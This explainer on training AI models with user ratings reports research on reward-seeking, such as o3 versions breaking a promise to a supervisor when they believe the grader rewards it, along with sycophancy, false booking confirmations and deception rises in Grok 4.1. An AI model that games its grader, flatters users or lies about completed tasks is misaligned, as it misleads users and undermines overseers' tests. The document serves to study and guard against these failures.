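In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then couldn't finish its programming task without it. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when the preferences were swapped. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

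The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, adds that the late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as in the 87% condition. The documents therefore didn't teach it to break promises, but it mostly stopped when it believed the grader would reward honesty.

The researchers also used purely stylistic choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets and uncertain on the others. The method also had trouble with one of its checks, in which a model that the researchers had trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three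 of four sets.

These results concern programming tasks scored by an automatic grader rather than by thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI never released these versions of o3. They don't show that training on user ratings produces reward-seeking, but they are a reason to be careful with any test that a model could recognise. A reward-seeking model can pass a test for flattery by inferring that the test penalises flattery.

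### Whether complaints expose the problem

The argument for user feedback is that users notice faults that annotators and model judges miss, and that a model which games its reward will soon annoy its users. The earlier evidence on repairs supports the first claim. OpenAI considers thumbs ratings useful because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. User feedback also helped reveal the GPT-4o problem within two days of release.

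But by then the update had reached all 500 million weekly users, and the metrics from the smaller A/B test group had not shown a problem. The booking experiment shows a different weakness. A user who believes the ticket is booked gives a good rating immediately and complains only after discovering the problem at the station, when training has already rewarded the lie. In the therapy experiment, the user may never complain, because they wanted the encouragement.

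Some thumbs-down ratings come from users who disliked a correct answer. A cat owner who is told that the cat needs a carrier may well click thumbs down, and a drafter trained on that click would learn not to mention carriers. A reviewer who checked the answer against the pet policy would leave it unchanged. Thumbs-down ratings are therefore safer for choosing which traces a person should read than as a direct reward.

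### Delayed ratings

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. *RLHS* (2025) tested a related idea with an AI consultant. Before rating its advice, evaluators saw a simulation of what would probably happen to someone who followed it. In three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, training on these ratings instead of immediate ones produced advice that served users better, and satisfaction stayed high. The method depends on accurately simulating the consequences, which the paper acknowledges is difficult when they unfold over a long time.

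The railway service could skip the simulation and ask passengers after their journey whether the advice had been correct. This would expose a false booking, but the ratings would be fewer and arrive later. If 50 people a day replied instead of 200, the test that now takes 37 days would take 149. Asking later also doesn't help when passengers never find out that the advice was wrong. A passenger who travels without a carrier and meets no inspector will report that the advice was fine.

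### Separate checks for flattery and accuracy

A useful way to check for flattery is to ask the same question several times, changing only what the user claims to believe. Sharma and colleagues did this by adding sentences such as "I think the answer is [incorrect answer], but I'm really not sure". Suggesting a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27% in the five assistants they tested. The railway team could add equal numbers of true and false beliefs to 100 questions with known answers and count how often the pipeline's answer changed. With this balance, a drafter couldn't pass by always contradicting the user.

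The check should cover the whole pipeline, including any component that supplies information about the user. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points. OpenAI also saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases. A drafter that passes the check when tested on its own could still fail once the service starts storing and using information about its passengers.

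A system still needs a separate check when a model replaces users as the judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model against judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by about three points. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

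Measuring sycophancy doesn't help much if a bad result can't stop a release. When xAI compared Grok 4.1 with its previous model on live traffic in November 2025, users preferred the new one 64.78% of the time. xAI's *Grok 4.1 model card* (2025) reports separate results for deception and sycophancy. The sycophancy score, where lower is better, rose from 0.07 to 0.19 with reasoning and 0.23 without, according to Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please*. The deception rate rose from 0.43 to 0.49 with reasoning and 0.46 without, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*. xAI released the model despite these results. Approval and sycophancy rose together, but these figures don't show whether training on user ratings was the cause.

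### Limits on the weight of user signals

Giving user ratings a low weight limits their effect on the model but doesn't change what they reward. At Meta, even the lower weight on hearts halved the number of follow-up questions. The right weight also depends on the other rewards. In the example above with invented weights, a weight of 0.4 on thumbs was harmless until another reward diluted the primary one. A team should therefore check the balance again whenever it adds a reward, even one unrelated to user feedback.

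*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes limiting the behaviour instead of the weight. From the models that are no more sycophantic than the one before training, the method chooses the one closest, in KL divergence, to what ordinary RLHF would produce. In the earlier calculation, this would hold flattery at 10% instead of letting it rise to 80%, and training could still improve answers in other ways. The method needs a reliable measure of sycophancy, and the starting model may already be too sycophantic. Claude 2, for example, showed sycophancy before its reinforcement learning began.

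### Expert review that can block a launch

OpenAI's testers can now stop a release. Of the company's changes, this one addresses the GPT-4o failure most directly, because the testers' unease was the only warning before launch. Willison (2025), a software developer, considers the company's biggest mistake to be trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the testers.

The evidence for this remedy is a single warning that turned out to be correct. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well, and a company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little. One compromise is to let any reviewer hold a launch until someone has devised a test for the concern. A report that the tone felt wrong could have led OpenAI to measure sycophancy before releasing the update.

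Reviewers can be fooled too. Wen's evaluators were experienced and earned more for correct judgements, but within their time limits they accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers about the passages. This is a reason for the railway service to have someone who knows the rules check a few dozen answers against the policy, with no time limit and before seeing the A/B result.
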